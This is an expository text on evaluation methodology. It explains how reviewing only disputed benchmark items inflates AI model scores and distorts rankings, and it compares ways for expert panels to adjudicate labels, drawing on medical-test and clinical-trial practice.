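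The practice had defenders. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* accepts that it introduces a bias but finds that, for specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative), the bias is small and generally smaller than the bias from trusting culture. This is a fair point, because leaving wrong labels in place also biases the result. On the contract law benchmark, the original 80% is wrong if the lawyers are right about the 90 labels. But the defence shows only that one biased number may be closer to the truth than another, and an evaluator who also checks some cases where the model and the label agree doesn't have to choose between them.

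Critics of discrepant resolution mostly won the argument. By 2002, the CDC could point to newly cleared tests whose package inserts gave results against an independent standard, without discrepant resolution. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on evaluating tests without a perfect standard and notes that experts typically advise against the method. It is still used, however. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes further testing of 62 conflicting results and reports that agreement on positive cases then improved to 95.3%.

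### Mistakes that the key and the model share

Discrepant resolution inflates a score more when the key and the model tend to be wrong about the same items. Suppose that on a yes-or-no benchmark the key and the model are each wrong on 10% of the items. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 1% of the items (0.10 × 0.10), which inflates the score by about one point. If they are wrong about exactly the same items, the model matches every label, so there are no disagreements to review and it scores 100%, which is ten points too high.

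The FDA's example is closer to the bad case. Of 220 people, the older test was wrong for 15 and the new one for eight, and both were wrong for seven of the same people. If the mistakes were unrelated, the average overlap would be about half a person (15 × 8 ÷ 220). The figures are illustrative, but the situation is realistic because a faint infection is hard for any test to detect.

Annotators and models are likely to share some mistakes on normative questions because they have learned from much the same material. The Kansas cap on damages was struck down in 2019, for example, but an annotator who relied on an older textbook would write that it still applies, and a model trained on many older texts might give the same answer. Many people also wrongly believe that an undercover police officer in the United States must admit to being one if asked. Crowd workers may share this misconception,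 and a model trained on what people like them write online may repeat it.

Moral questions are harder still, because a whole society can share a mistaken opinion. If benchmarks had existed in 1900, a panel of respectable men and a model trained on newspapers would probably have agreed that women should not vote, so a review of disputed items would have missed the error. The label might have been an accurate record of majority opinion, but it would have been wrong as a moral claim, and the model's agreement would not have been evidence for it.

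Agreement between the label and the model is therefore weaker evidence of correctness on legal and ethical questions than on arithmetic, where two people who make mistakes independently will seldom reach the same wrong number. Reviewers need to check items where the label and a strong model agree to find out how often both are wrong.

### Sampling the agreed items

The remedy is to have the panel review a random sample of the agreed items in the same way as the disputed ones. According to the FDA, an unbiased estimate requires resolving the disputed cases with a reference standard and checking at least some of the agreed cases.

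On the contract law benchmark, the evaluator draws 200 of the 800 agreed items at random and shuffles them in with the 200 disputed ones. The lawyers get the same instructions and the same time for each item. They find that the common answer is wrong on 16 of the sampled items, or 8%. Every sampled item stands for four agreed items, so the evaluator estimates that 64 of the 800 are wrong. The corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is

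0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.736 + 0.090 = 82.6%

The improvement shrinks from nine points to 2.6, because the model should gain credit on 90 disputed items but lose it on an estimated 64 agreed items.

Pooling the 400 reviewed items without weighting them would put the model's accuracy at 68.5%, since it was right on 184 agreed and 90 disputed items (274 of 400). That estimate is far too low because disputed items make up half of the reviewed set but only a fifth of the benchmark.

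Since the lawyers saw only a sample, the estimate needs an interval. If *n* is the number of agreed items in the sample and *N* the number of agreed items in the benchmark, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × a × √[ p(1 − p)/n × (1 − n/N) ]

The last factor shrinks the margin as the sample approaches the whole group. Here the margin is 2.6 points, so the interval runs from 80.0% to 85.2%. The reported 89% is well outside this interval, but the original 80% is at its edge, so the evidence that the model is better than its original score is weak.

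The table shows how the interval changes with sample size. In every row, 8% of the sampled items are wrong and the lawyers review all 200 disputed items.

| Agreed items sampled | Found wrong | Total reviews | 95% interval around 82.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 250 | 76.8% to 88.4% |
| 100 | 8 | 300 | 78.6% to 86.6% |
| 200 | 16 | 400 | 80.0% to 85.2% |
| 400 | 32 | 600 | 81.1% to 84.1% |
| 800 | 64 | 1,000 | No sampling error |

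These intervals describe the model's accuracy on these 1,000 questions. If the evaluator treats the questions as a random sample of contract law questions in general, the margin in the 200-item row grows from 2.6 to about 3.5 points.

The formula is unreliable in very small samples, especially when the panel finds no errors, because it then wrongly gives a margin of zero. If the lawyers had checked 20 agreed items and found all of them right, up to about 14% of the agreed answers could still be wrong at the usual 95% confidence level. The reported score could then be as much as 11 points too high.

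An evaluator who has only 200 reviews and wants to measure accuracy needs to review agreed items as well as disputed ones. Survey statisticians divide a fixed number of reviews among groups in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the spread of results within it. Results vary more among disputed items, but there are four times as many agreed items, so a mistake in estimating their error rate has a larger effect on the accuracy estimate. With the error rates above, the rule assigns about 137 reviews to agreed items and 63 to disputed ones, for a margin of error of 3.9 points. The evaluator doesn't know these rates in advance, but a small pilot can estimate them well enough.

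Disputed items are the best ones to review when the aim is to repair the key rather than to measure the model, because reviewers find many more wrong labels per hour among them. In the example, the lawyers find an error in 45% of the disputed items and 8% of the agreed ones. Reporting the result of such a search as a measurement causes problems.

Sampling also doesn't correct the panel's own mistakes. If every agreed answer were right but the lawyers wrongly rejected 4% of them, the estimate would be 3.2 points too low. Any second opinion has to cover some of the 184 items that the lawyers approved, as well as the 16 they rejected. If the evaluator rechecks only the rejected items, the count of wrong answers can only fall, which repeats discrepant resolution on a smaller scale. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues, writing about medical versions of this remedy, say that further research is needed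 on whether sampling the agreed cases removes the bias when the resolver is itself an imperfect test.

### Two reviews of AI benchmarks

AI researchers have often looked for wrong labels by checking items where a model disagrees with the label. Northcutt and colleagues, for example, had crowd workers check items that a trained model confidently placed in a different category. This kind of review gives a minimum number of wrong labels, because the unchecked items may contain more. It can't give a corrected score for the model used to choose the items, because any wrong labels the model agreed with went unchecked, and correcting them would lower its score.

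Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, applied the idea to language models and reported corrected scores. They used four datasets whose labels record whether a text is consistent with a source, such as a summary with the article it summarises. They drew 160 items from each and combined the answers of four models: GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The combined answer differed from the label on 17.5% to 39.4% of the items, depending on the dataset. Two of the researchers then judged the disputed items without seeing the label or the models' answer, and discussed those they disagreed on. They concluded that between 6.2% and 21.2% of all the labels were wrong.

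These figures are useful as minimum error rates if the two researchers judged well. The model scores are less reliable because Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever the combined answer matched it, a practice called discrepant resolution. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83% and PaLM 2's from 71% to 81%. Some of that rise probably comes from items where the label and the combined answer were both wrong, but it is unlikely that all of it does. The two agreed on about 72% of the items, so roughly 14% of the agreed answers would have to be wrong to cancel a ten-point rise. Reviewing a sample of the agreed items would have shown how many were wrong.

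In the study, when the combined models were more than 95% confident in an answer that differed from the label, over two thirds of those labels were wrong. Someone correcting the answer key could start with those items, then move to ones where the models were less confident.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, reviewed some items on which two models both matched the label, as well as those on which either differed from it. They were comparing JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at judging other models' answers. Of 990 items from three benchmarks, they reviewed all 163 on which at least one model differed from the label and 20 controls chosen effectively at random from the other 827. The reviewers did not know which items were controls, and they confirmed the label on 18 of them and could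 not decide on the other two.

The review substantially raised both models' measured accuracy on HaluEval, a benchmark that tests whether an answer is supported by the evidence provided with it. JEV and GPT-6 both disagreed with the label on 26 of the 240 HaluEval items in the study, and the reviewers agreed with the models on 24 of these. With the corrected labels, JEV's accuracy rose from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%.

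The controls show that the reviewers were not rejecting labels wholesale. But 20 items are too few to estimate how many agreed answers are wrong, and only six of them came from HaluEval. If 5% of the agreed HaluEval answers were wrong, a sample of six would contain no errors about three times in four. At that error rate, GPT-6's true accuracy would be about 94% rather than 98.3%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their review is "not a random audit" and present the corrected scores as a check on how sensitive their results are to wrong labels.

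Rao and Callison-Burch compared JEV with three inexpensive language models and found that the three repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. This matters when choosing a resolver. If the label and the first model agree on an answer and a second model approves it, all three may be making the same mistake.

### Comparing several models

When a benchmark ranks several models, reviewing only the items where one of them disagrees with the label can change the ranking. Suppose a yes-or-no benchmark has 1,000 items, 100 of them mislabeled. Models A and B each give the right answer on 850 items, made up of 800 of the 900 correctly labeled items and 50 of the 100 mislabeled ones, but A is right on one half of the mislabeled items and B on the other.

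An evaluator now reviews every item on which A disagrees with the key and corrects the 50 wrong labels found there. A gains 50 points and keeps its undeserved credit for the 50 wrong labels it matched, which nobody has reviewed. B loses 50 points because it had matched exactly the labels that the evaluator corrected.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Score on the original key | 85% | 85% |
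| Score after a review of A's disputes only | 90% | 80% |
| Score after a review of both models' disputes | 85% | 85% |

The review created a ten-point gap between two equal models, even though every correction was sound. A similar gap can arise without any plan to favour a model, for example if only one developer appeals against labels.

The results of Nahum and colleagues may contain some of this distortion, because they chose which labels to review based on the disagreements of four large language models. In a ranking by how well each model's scores separated consistent from inconsistent texts, two of those four models moved up, GPT-4 from third place to first and PaLM 2 from sixth to third. DeBERTa-v3, a much smaller model that was not among the four, fell from second to eighth. Its fall may be real, because the researchers had trained it on other items from the same datasets, and it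 may have learned to reproduce their labeling mistakes. Scores also rose for GPT-4o and a smaller version of GPT-4, which were not among the four, but models from the same company may well give similar answers to GPT-4's. Because the researchers reviewed only the disputed items, it is impossible to tell how much of the change in ranking is real.

An evaluator can keep label errors from changing the models' ranking by reviewing every item on which any model's answer differs from the label. On the remaining items, all the models gave the same answer, so a wrong label raises every score equally. To compare only two models on yes-or-no questions, the evaluator needs to review only the items on which they disagree, because the other items don't affect the difference between their scores. Li and colleagues compared JEV and GPT-6 this way. On the 240 HaluEval items, the original labels put JEV ahead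 by 0.8 points. The two models disagreed on only ten items, and the reviewers sided with GPT-6 on eight and JEV on two, which puts GPT-6 ahead by 2.5 points. That difference doesn't depend on the unreviewed labels, although each model's accuracy does.

A ranking repaired in this way is fair only to the models whose disputes the panel reviewed. Suppose the key contains another 40 wrong labels that A and B both matched. These don't affect the comparison between A and B, but if a better model, C, is tested later and answers those 40 items correctly, the benchmark will mark all 40 as errors. The evaluator then has to review C's disputes too and rescore A and B with the corrected key. Otherwise, C will lose four points to A and B on items it answered correctly.

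## Choosing the adjudicators and how they reach a verdict

The corrected scores in the contract law example relied on a panel of lawyers who all agreed. Real lawyers disagree, so an evaluator needs a rule for combining their opinions into one label. Different rules can produce different labels even when the same people read the same item.

### One item and five readers

In an invented item, a car insurance policy pays for theft from a car only if the car was "locked", defined on page nine as having the doors locked and the windows closed. A driver locks the doors but leaves the sunroof open, and a thief reaches in and takes a bag. Five lawyers separately answer whether the policy pays.

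| Reader | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | The doors were locked. (She missed the definition.) |
| Ben | Yes | The doors were locked. (He missed it too.) |
| Chloe | Yes | A sunroof may not be a window, and courts read unclear policy terms in the customer's favour. |
| Dev | No | A sunroof is a window in the roof. |
| Ellen, the most senior | No | The definition is there to rule out openings like this one. |

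Under **majority vote**, the label is yes, by three to two. Reasons aren't counted, so nobody discovers that two of the three people who voted yes hadn't read page nine.

Many projects save money by using two readers and calling in a **third reader**, often a senior one, only when the first two disagree. Suppose Ellen is the third reader and the first two come from the other four. Of the six possible pairs, three include Dev, and those pairs split, so Ellen decides for no. The other three pairs agree on yes. The label therefore depends on which two readers get the file. If the third reader doesn't know the earlier answers, this procedure gives the same result on a yes-or-no item as a majority vote of the same three people.

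In **discussion until consensus**, the readers first answer alone and then meet. Ellen opens by pointing to page nine, and Ana and Ben see their mistake and switch. Chloe still has a reasonable argument, but she drops it after twenty minutes to end the meeting. The panel records a unanimous no.

In the **Delphi method**, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, adjudicators exchange reasons without meeting. A coordinator collects written answers, sends everyone an anonymous summary of the reasons, and asks them to answer again. Ana switches to no. Ben reads the definition too, but finds Chloe's argument convincing and stays with yes. The count is now three to two for no, and nobody changes their answer in the next round. If the rules require 80% agreement, the item gets no label.

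**Statistical pooling** gives more weight to readers who seem more reliable. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known version in 1979. It starts with the majority answers to all the items and estimates how often each reader matches them. It then uses those rates to recalculate the labels, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Suppose the estimated accuracy is 60% for Ana and Ben, 70% for Chloe, 80% for Dev and 90% for Ellen. If the right answer is no, the first three are wrong and the last two are right, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.0346. If the right answer is yes, the probability of the same votes is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0050. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, then

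P(no) = 0.0346 / (0.0346 + 0.0050) = 87%

The full method works on the same principle but estimates separate error rates for items whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no. It also assumes that readers make mistakes independently, but Ana and Ben did not.

| Procedure | Cost | How it fails | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Every reader reads every item. | The majority outvotes the one person who noticed something. | Dissenters cite a fact that the majority never mentions. |
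| Third reader | Two readings, plus a third for each split | One person's habits decide all the hard items. | The third reader's decisions lean heavily one way. |
| Discussion | Everyone's time, at the same hour | People give in to a senior or stubborn colleague. | Final verdicts keep matching one member's first vote. |
| Delphi | A coordinator and several rounds, often over weeks | People drift towards the middle to be agreeable. | Answers converge although nobody has offered a new reason. |
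| Statistical pooling | Many readings per reader, to estimate reliability | Readers who share a mistake look like the reliable ones. | Readers from one background all get low weights. |

In the labels on the French court decisions, the third expert chose no for 93% of the disputed pairs. Such one-sided verdicts from a third reader are a warning sign. The first two annotators may have kept seeing citations that weren't there, or the third may have been unusually strict. A fourth expert could have found out which by reading a few dozen of those pairs.

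### What extra readers add

Extra readers help only if they make different mistakes. In *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017) work out the case of assessors who each wrongly report an event 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two out of three will be wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If the three adjudicators always make the same errors, the error rate stays at 10%, and the money spent on the second and third is wasted.

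Kahan and colleagues also simulated trials in which each assessor misclassified 20% of cases. Going from one assessor to three raised a trial's chance of detecting a real treatment effect from 40.1% to 55.9% when the assessors were nearly independent, but only from 39.6% to 39.7% when they were highly correlated. Because doctors reading the same images usually agree quite strongly, Kahan and colleagues see little benefit in using more than three.

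The judgments of a legal panel's members can be highly correlated without anyone noticing. Three lawyers who trained in one state and use the same handbook will share that handbook's errors. Adding a lawyer from a different practice, such as one who represents customers when the others represent insurers, probably helps more than adding a fourth colleague from the same office.

Discussion affects both the error rate and the correlation. It can correct an oversight like Ana's, but if everyone follows a dominant member, the panel again has only one opinion. In the simulations, discussion was worthwhile when it reduced errors, but a very large rise in correlation could cancel a small reduction.

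### Votes and discussion on retinal photographs

Some of the best evidence on these procedures comes from diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the blood vessels at the back of the eye. Doctors grade photographs of the eye on a five-step scale from no disease to the most severe form. For *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs separately, then review every photograph they disagreed on until they reached agreement. The image-recognition models in the study are now old, but its comparison of labels is still useful.

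The consensus differed from the specialists' own majority vote on 113 of the 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to grade, and it was more severe on 97 of those. The panel placed 210 photographs at moderate disease or worse. The majority vote missed 25 of them, or 11.9%, and each specialist alone missed between 18% and 26%. Some of the difficulty came from dust on the lens, which can look like a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel and an early sign of the disease. The panel also found that the official definitions left gaps between grades. Many of the specialists' disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions.

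The choice of answer key changed the models' scores. Krause and colleagues measured the probability that a model would rank a randomly chosen photograph with moderate or worse disease above one without it.

| Model | Majority key | Consensus key |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The two weaker models scored better on the majority key than on the consensus key, while the best model scored the same on both. For detecting even mild disease, sharper images raised the score from 0.952 to 0.984 on the consensus key, but by less than 0.01 on the majority key. This is likely because a microaneurysm may fill only one pixel of a small image, and the majority vote had missed many of the same faint spots. A developer with only the majority key might have decided that sharper images were not worth the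 computing power.

A weakness of this comparison is that the study treats the consensus as the truth, even though it came from the same three people as the majority vote. Nobody examined the patients again to see whether the 25 extra cases were real. Krause and colleagues show that discussion led the specialists to change their grades, mostly to more severe ones, and the accounts of dust and missed spots make it plausible that the new grades were more accurate.

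A different panel might have reached different answers. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) tested this by comparing five panels of three retina specialists on the same 499 images. One panel met in person. The other four worked remotely, passing each disputed image around until they agreed, and two of these also filled in a form about specific features of the eye. The remote panels agreed very closely with the in-person panel, with weighted kappas from 0.921 to 0.963. Weighted kappa treats a near miss on the scale as a small disagreement, so these figures aren't comparable with the 0.33 for the French lawyers. The form didn't clearly improve agreement, but the panels that used it needed fewer rounds. The study did not test whether the procedures changed a model's score.

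In *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (2018), Domalpally, Trane and colleagues had experienced readers grade 129 eyes using single readers, a third-reader system and majority vote, then repeated each method with other readers. Majority vote was the most reproducible, but it left 11% of the eyes without a usable grade, compared with 1.5% for each of the other two methods. They therefore preferred the third-reader system.

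Discarding items can easily distort a benchmark. In *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, three doctors graded each eye, and the researchers discarded any eye that received three different grades. The remaining eyes are probably easier for a model to grade as well. An evaluator who drops legal items because no verdict won a majority should at least report how many there were.

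### Medical AI evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Recent medical evaluations use several of these procedures. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged 19,000 AI answers without discussing them. Two physicians read most of the items, and a tenth physician joined when there was no majority. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), two senior specialists studied each hospital case separately, met to agree on a diagnosis, and only then reviewed the ward's diagnosis and scored one from a model. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians themselves worked out the answers to 50 flagged items from a clinical calculation benchmark. Working out the answer is better than any vote when the answer is a number.

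OpenAI used physician agreement differently in HealthBench, a set of health conversations that it released in 2025. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether each reply meets the criteria in a rubric. To check this grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician judgments of whether a reply met a given criterion. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.709, while agreement between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme.

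Such a result suggests that the grader could replace one of the physicians without much loss, but it can't show that either is right. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Since 94.1% of the cases had exactly two physicians, nearly all the splits were ties.

Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases with no marked uncertainty. When the only problem was that medicine had no clear answer, the rate was about the same, at 13.4%.

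Hard questions may still divide experts. The physicians graded replies, and two doctors can agree that a reply handles an open medical question well even if they disagree on the answer. The information gaps also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Still, an evaluator whose lawyers keep disagreeing should check that the items contain all the necessary facts before hiring more lawyers.

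Some of the remaining disagreement may come from individual graders being inconsistent. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who looked at the same borderline breast biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. No HealthBench physician graded a case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from physicians who would grade the same case differently a second time. A legal panel can measure this with little extra work by mixing a few old items in with new ones after a month.

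Using a language model as the adjudicator saves a lot of money, but the model may apply a different standard than human experts would. On the Chinese medical benchmark *ClinConsensus* (2026), GPT-5.1 judged that replies met 36.9% of the criteria, while two groups of physicians put the figure at 51.0% and 54.3%. Rankings were less affected than scores, and GPT-5.1 shared four of its top five models with a grader trained on physicians' verdicts. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five AI judges with clinicians on eleven criteria, in which even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria and combining the judges helped little. The paper therefore recommends checking an AI judge against physicians separately for each criterion. On legal items, an AI judge might be reliable about deadlines but not about what counts as reasonable care.

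### Committees in clinical trials

Drug trials have the most formal version of this process. In a trial that counts strokes or heart attacks, for example, doctors at each hospital report the ones they see. According to *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, the hospitals then typically send their records and scans to a central group of experts, whose assessment usually replaces the local one in the analysis. This group, called a clinical endpoint committee, normally doesn't know which treatment a patient received, and a written charter sets out how it works. *Centralized adjudication of cardiovascular end points in cardiovascular and noncardiovascular pharmacologic trials* (2015) presents a specialist meeting's recommendations on membership and charters.

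*Description of STRIVE-ON Study Protocol* gives a good example from a trial of a drug for bleeding around the brain. Four intensive-care physicians, independent of the sponsor, decide whether the drug caused a patient's drop in blood pressure. Two review each case, and if they disagree, a third decides. The charter, ratified before the trial began, defines the committee's membership, its responsibilities, and the materials its members receive.

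It is less clear that all this work changes results. The Cochrane review *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* covers 47 trials with 275,078 patients. On average, committees and local doctors produced the same estimates of how well treatments worked (ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.97 to 1.04). The estimates showed signs of differing when the local doctors knew who had received which treatment, so Cochrane suggests that committees may matter most in those trials.

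*Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) examined seven trials with 46,691 patients. Committees confirmed 88% to 99% of reported cardiovascular deaths but only 62% to 88% of reported hospital stays for heart failure. Patients whose hospital stays they rejected were about as likely to die later as those whose stays they confirmed, so some of the rejected events were probably real. In the PARAGON-HF trial, nearly 92% of rejections were for inadequate paperwork. That trial's result was borderline on the committee's count and nominally positive on the local doctors' count. By one estimate, committees cost over £2,000 per corrected event. Novartis sponsored all seven trials and employs several of the researchers, so it has an interest in whether committees are necessary.

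Evaluators of AI systems shouldn't take too much comfort from the Cochrane average. A trial compares two groups, and if the local doctors don't know who got the drug, their mistakes affect both groups alike. The errors make a treatment look less effective than it is, but they don't favour either side. A comparison of two models works the same way if the key's errors are random. On yes-or-no items with a share *e* of wrong labels,

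measured gap = true gap × (1 − 2e)

If 10% of the labels are wrong, models that are actually right on 95% and 85% of the items score 86% and 78%. Both scores are misleading, but the better model still ranks higher. If one model shares more of the labels' errors than the other, however, the ranking can change too, and careful adjudication matters more than in a blinded trial.

### Panels without a biopsy

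A doctor who grades a scan may later learn from a biopsy or the patient's death that she was wrong. Over time, such results show which readers and procedures are good. But Kahan and colleagues point out that no gold standard exists for reading images of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, so nobody can calculate the assessors' true error rates.

An evaluator can test adjudicators more fully on legal items than on moral ones. On legal items, the evaluator can use questions that a statute or later ruling clearly settles, and drop candidates who do badly. The results are evidence of the candidates' care and knowledge, but they reveal less about their judgment in open cases. On moral items, the evaluator can usually test only facts and logic. For example, the evaluator can check whether an adjudicator noticed that a patient had refused treatment, but not whether the adjudicator gave the refusal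 the right weight.

Statistical pooling is risky for ethical questions. Dawid and Skene's method has no outside information about who is right, so it estimates each annotator's reliability from how often they agree with the others. If four of five annotators share a religious background and the fifth doesn't, the method may rate the fifth as unreliable and give her vote less weight. That might be sensible when the question is whether a patient has a disease, but on a moral question it treats a minority position as a measurement error.

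Discussion carries over better, because people can correct oversights about facts and rules in any subject. Legal panels could use a form like the one that helped the eye specialists. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which is about Chinese judgments, provides suitable categories. These separate general rules from judgments about the particular case, and factual claims from normative ones, and mark the step that matches a rule to the facts. If the five lawyers had used such a form for the stolen bag, Ana and Ben would have had to write down the rule and would probably have found page nine. That would leave only one step in dispute, whether a sunroof is a window.

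Consensus is riskier on moral questions than on medical grading. Retina specialists make their labels more useful when they agree on where to draw the line between two grades, but ethicists who agree on one answer about a promise to a dying father may have done so only to end the argument. A panel on moral items should therefore exchange reasons and vote again, without requiring its members to agree.

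### Experts on moral questions

The panel should match the authority that the evaluator chose for the label. If the label is based on what a state's courts have held, the adjudicators should be lawyers who know that state's law. If it is based on a written policy, people who administer the policy are better placed than professors. If it is based on majority opinion, the evaluator needs a proper sample of the population instead of a panel. Choosing adjudicators is difficult when the label is supposed to reflect what is right.

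Peter Singer argued in "Moral Experts" (1972) that moral philosophers have an advantage because they are trained to spot bad arguments, understand moral concepts, and have time to collect the facts and think. All of this should help with a complicated item.

Expert training may not protect adjudicators from irrelevant influences. In "Expertise in Moral Reasoning?" (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers and other people the same moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's, even among specialists in ethics. A verdict is less trustworthy if it depends on which item came before, so the evaluator should at least shuffle the items differently for each panel member.

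Philosophers also disagree about which moral theory is right. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, roughly a third favoured each of the main families of theory, which put consequences, duties or character first. If an evaluator picks three philosophers at random from such a population, the chance that most of them put consequences first is about 26% (3 × ⅓² × ⅔ + ⅓³). On items where the theories conflict, the label could depend on who was picked.

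It seems best to treat moral expertise as real but limited. A nurse judging a medical ethics item knows what happens on a ward at night, and a philosopher may notice that two of the panel's verdicts contradict each other. Both can find mistakes in a label, but their credentials don't entitle them to overrule a colleague who has made no mistake and still disagrees.

### Seniority and dissent

A senior member can end a discussion without intending to. In the insurance example, Chloe's argument was left out of the record because Ellen spoke first and the panel had to agree. The Mishnah, an early collection of rabbinic law, has judges in capital cases give their opinions starting with the most junior, so that nobody has to contradict a superior.

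Written votes before the meeting serve the same purpose and also let the evaluator compare each member's first view with the final verdict. Suppose a panel changes its majority verdict on 30 items after discussion and moves towards the senior member's first vote on 28 of them. The others may have deferred to her, or she may be the best lawyer on the panel. To find out, the evaluator can have two new lawyers judge those 28 items using only the unsigned written reasons from each side.

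The published key should include the final vote and the dissenters' reasons, as appeal court rulings do. A later user can then see that a label passed by three to two and why the two objected. This takes almost no extra work if the panel has already written its reasons down.

### Lay members

Many institutions already mix experts with ordinary people. In some German criminal courts, two lay judges sit with one professional and can outvote the professional. US federal rules require the boards that review research on human subjects to include at least one nonscientist and one person from outside the institution.

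The case for lay members is strongest when the standard refers to ordinary people. Legal questions often depend on what a reasonable person would have done, or how a customer would have understood an advertisement, and lawyers have no special insight into either. On moral items, lay members may belong to the group that a decision affects, and they are less likely to share a profession's blind spots. For example, a panel of doctors might all think it obvious that a patient should hear the truth at once.

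However, lay readers are more likely to miss a definition or misunderstand a legal term, and they may defer to the professionals adjudicating with them. A single lay member also can't represent the public, but the evaluator may use her presence to suggest public approval that nobody has measured.

An evaluator should leave out lay votes on labels that state what a statute or precedent requires, because they add noise. Lay members are worth including when a label concerns reasonableness or ethics, provided they vote before the experts speak and there are enough of them, perhaps half the panel, to keep the experts from dominating. The evaluator should also report lay and expert votes separately, because if most of the lawyers say yes and most of the lay members say no, that split is more informative than the combined majority.

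### Who picks and pays the panel

A developer gains when a panel overturns labels against its model, so it has a conflict of interest if it also chooses the panel. This can bias the verdict even if every adjudicator is honest. If 60% of the lawyers in a field think a label is right and 40% think the model is right, a random panel of three will side with the model 35% of the time. A developer who has read the lawyers' published articles can pick three from the 40% and get a verdict for the model every time.

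The people who built the benchmark also have a conflict of interest, because every overturned label is an admission of error. They know the items best, but they should not break ties, because they would be judging their own labels. They should explain their reasoning in writing and leave the vote to others.

Clinical trials differ in how much independence they require of adjudicators. *Sugammadex, neostigmine, and postoperative pulmonary complications* describes a committee whose decisions are completely independent of the team running the trial. In *Avoiding routine gastric residual volume measurement in neonatal critical care*, all the reviewers are co-applicants on the trial. The rationale is that they have little opportunity for bias because they don't know which treatment each infant received. They also don't review infants from their own hospitals.

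That reasoning is sound for reviewers who have already been chosen, if the blinding works, but it doesn't address how they are chosen. A lawyer picked for sharing the model's reading of the law will favour that reading without knowing that it is the model's. The FDA advises experts constructing a reference standard for a medical test to do so independently of the new test's results. By the same logic, whoever appoints a legal panel should not know which readings would help which model.

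Good lawyers expect a fee, and often only the developer is willing to pay it. The developer can give the money to a university or professional body, which draws the panel by lot from a list of qualified people and pays them the same fee whatever they decide. The developer may object to a member for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor, but shouldn't be able to remove people for their opinions. If a developer recruits its own panel, as OpenAI did for HealthBench, it should publish how it chose the members, what it paid them and how each one voted. Outsiders can then check the verdicts by giving a sample of the items to people the developer didn't choose.

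## What the adjudicators may see

The way an evaluator presents an item can influence even an independent panel. A lawyer who first learns that the label is "no" and a famous model answered "yes" may just decide which to trust instead of working out the answer herself. Blinding hides from her which answer is the label and which is the model's.

In one invented item, a shop's policy lets customers return unused goods within 30 days for a refund. A customer fills a new kettle once to check for leaks, dislikes the handle and brings it back the next day. What does the shop owe her? The label is "nothing" and the model's answer is "a full refund".

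### A blinded protocol

The evaluator first shuffles a random sample of agreed items in with the disputed ones without saying which are which. Each adjudicator then works alone:

1. She reads the question, the complete returns policy and the statement of what the label stands for, but no proposed answer. She records her own answer and how sure she is, and she can't change this record later.
2. She sees the two answers, marked A and B, in random order and in the same plain style. She chooses A, B, both or neither, or reports that the question is defective.
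3. Before talking to any colleague, she writes a short reason that names the words or facts her verdict depends on.

The fresh judgment guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Random order keeps a preference for the first answer from helping either side. Without a named source, the adjudicator can't defer to the key's authors or mark down a machine's answer, and the uniform style makes it harder for an answer to win because it is better written. Colleagues can check the written reason against the policy. Agreed items are included because an adjudicator who sees only disputed ones soon learns that somebody has questioned every label in her pile, and she may start looking for faults.

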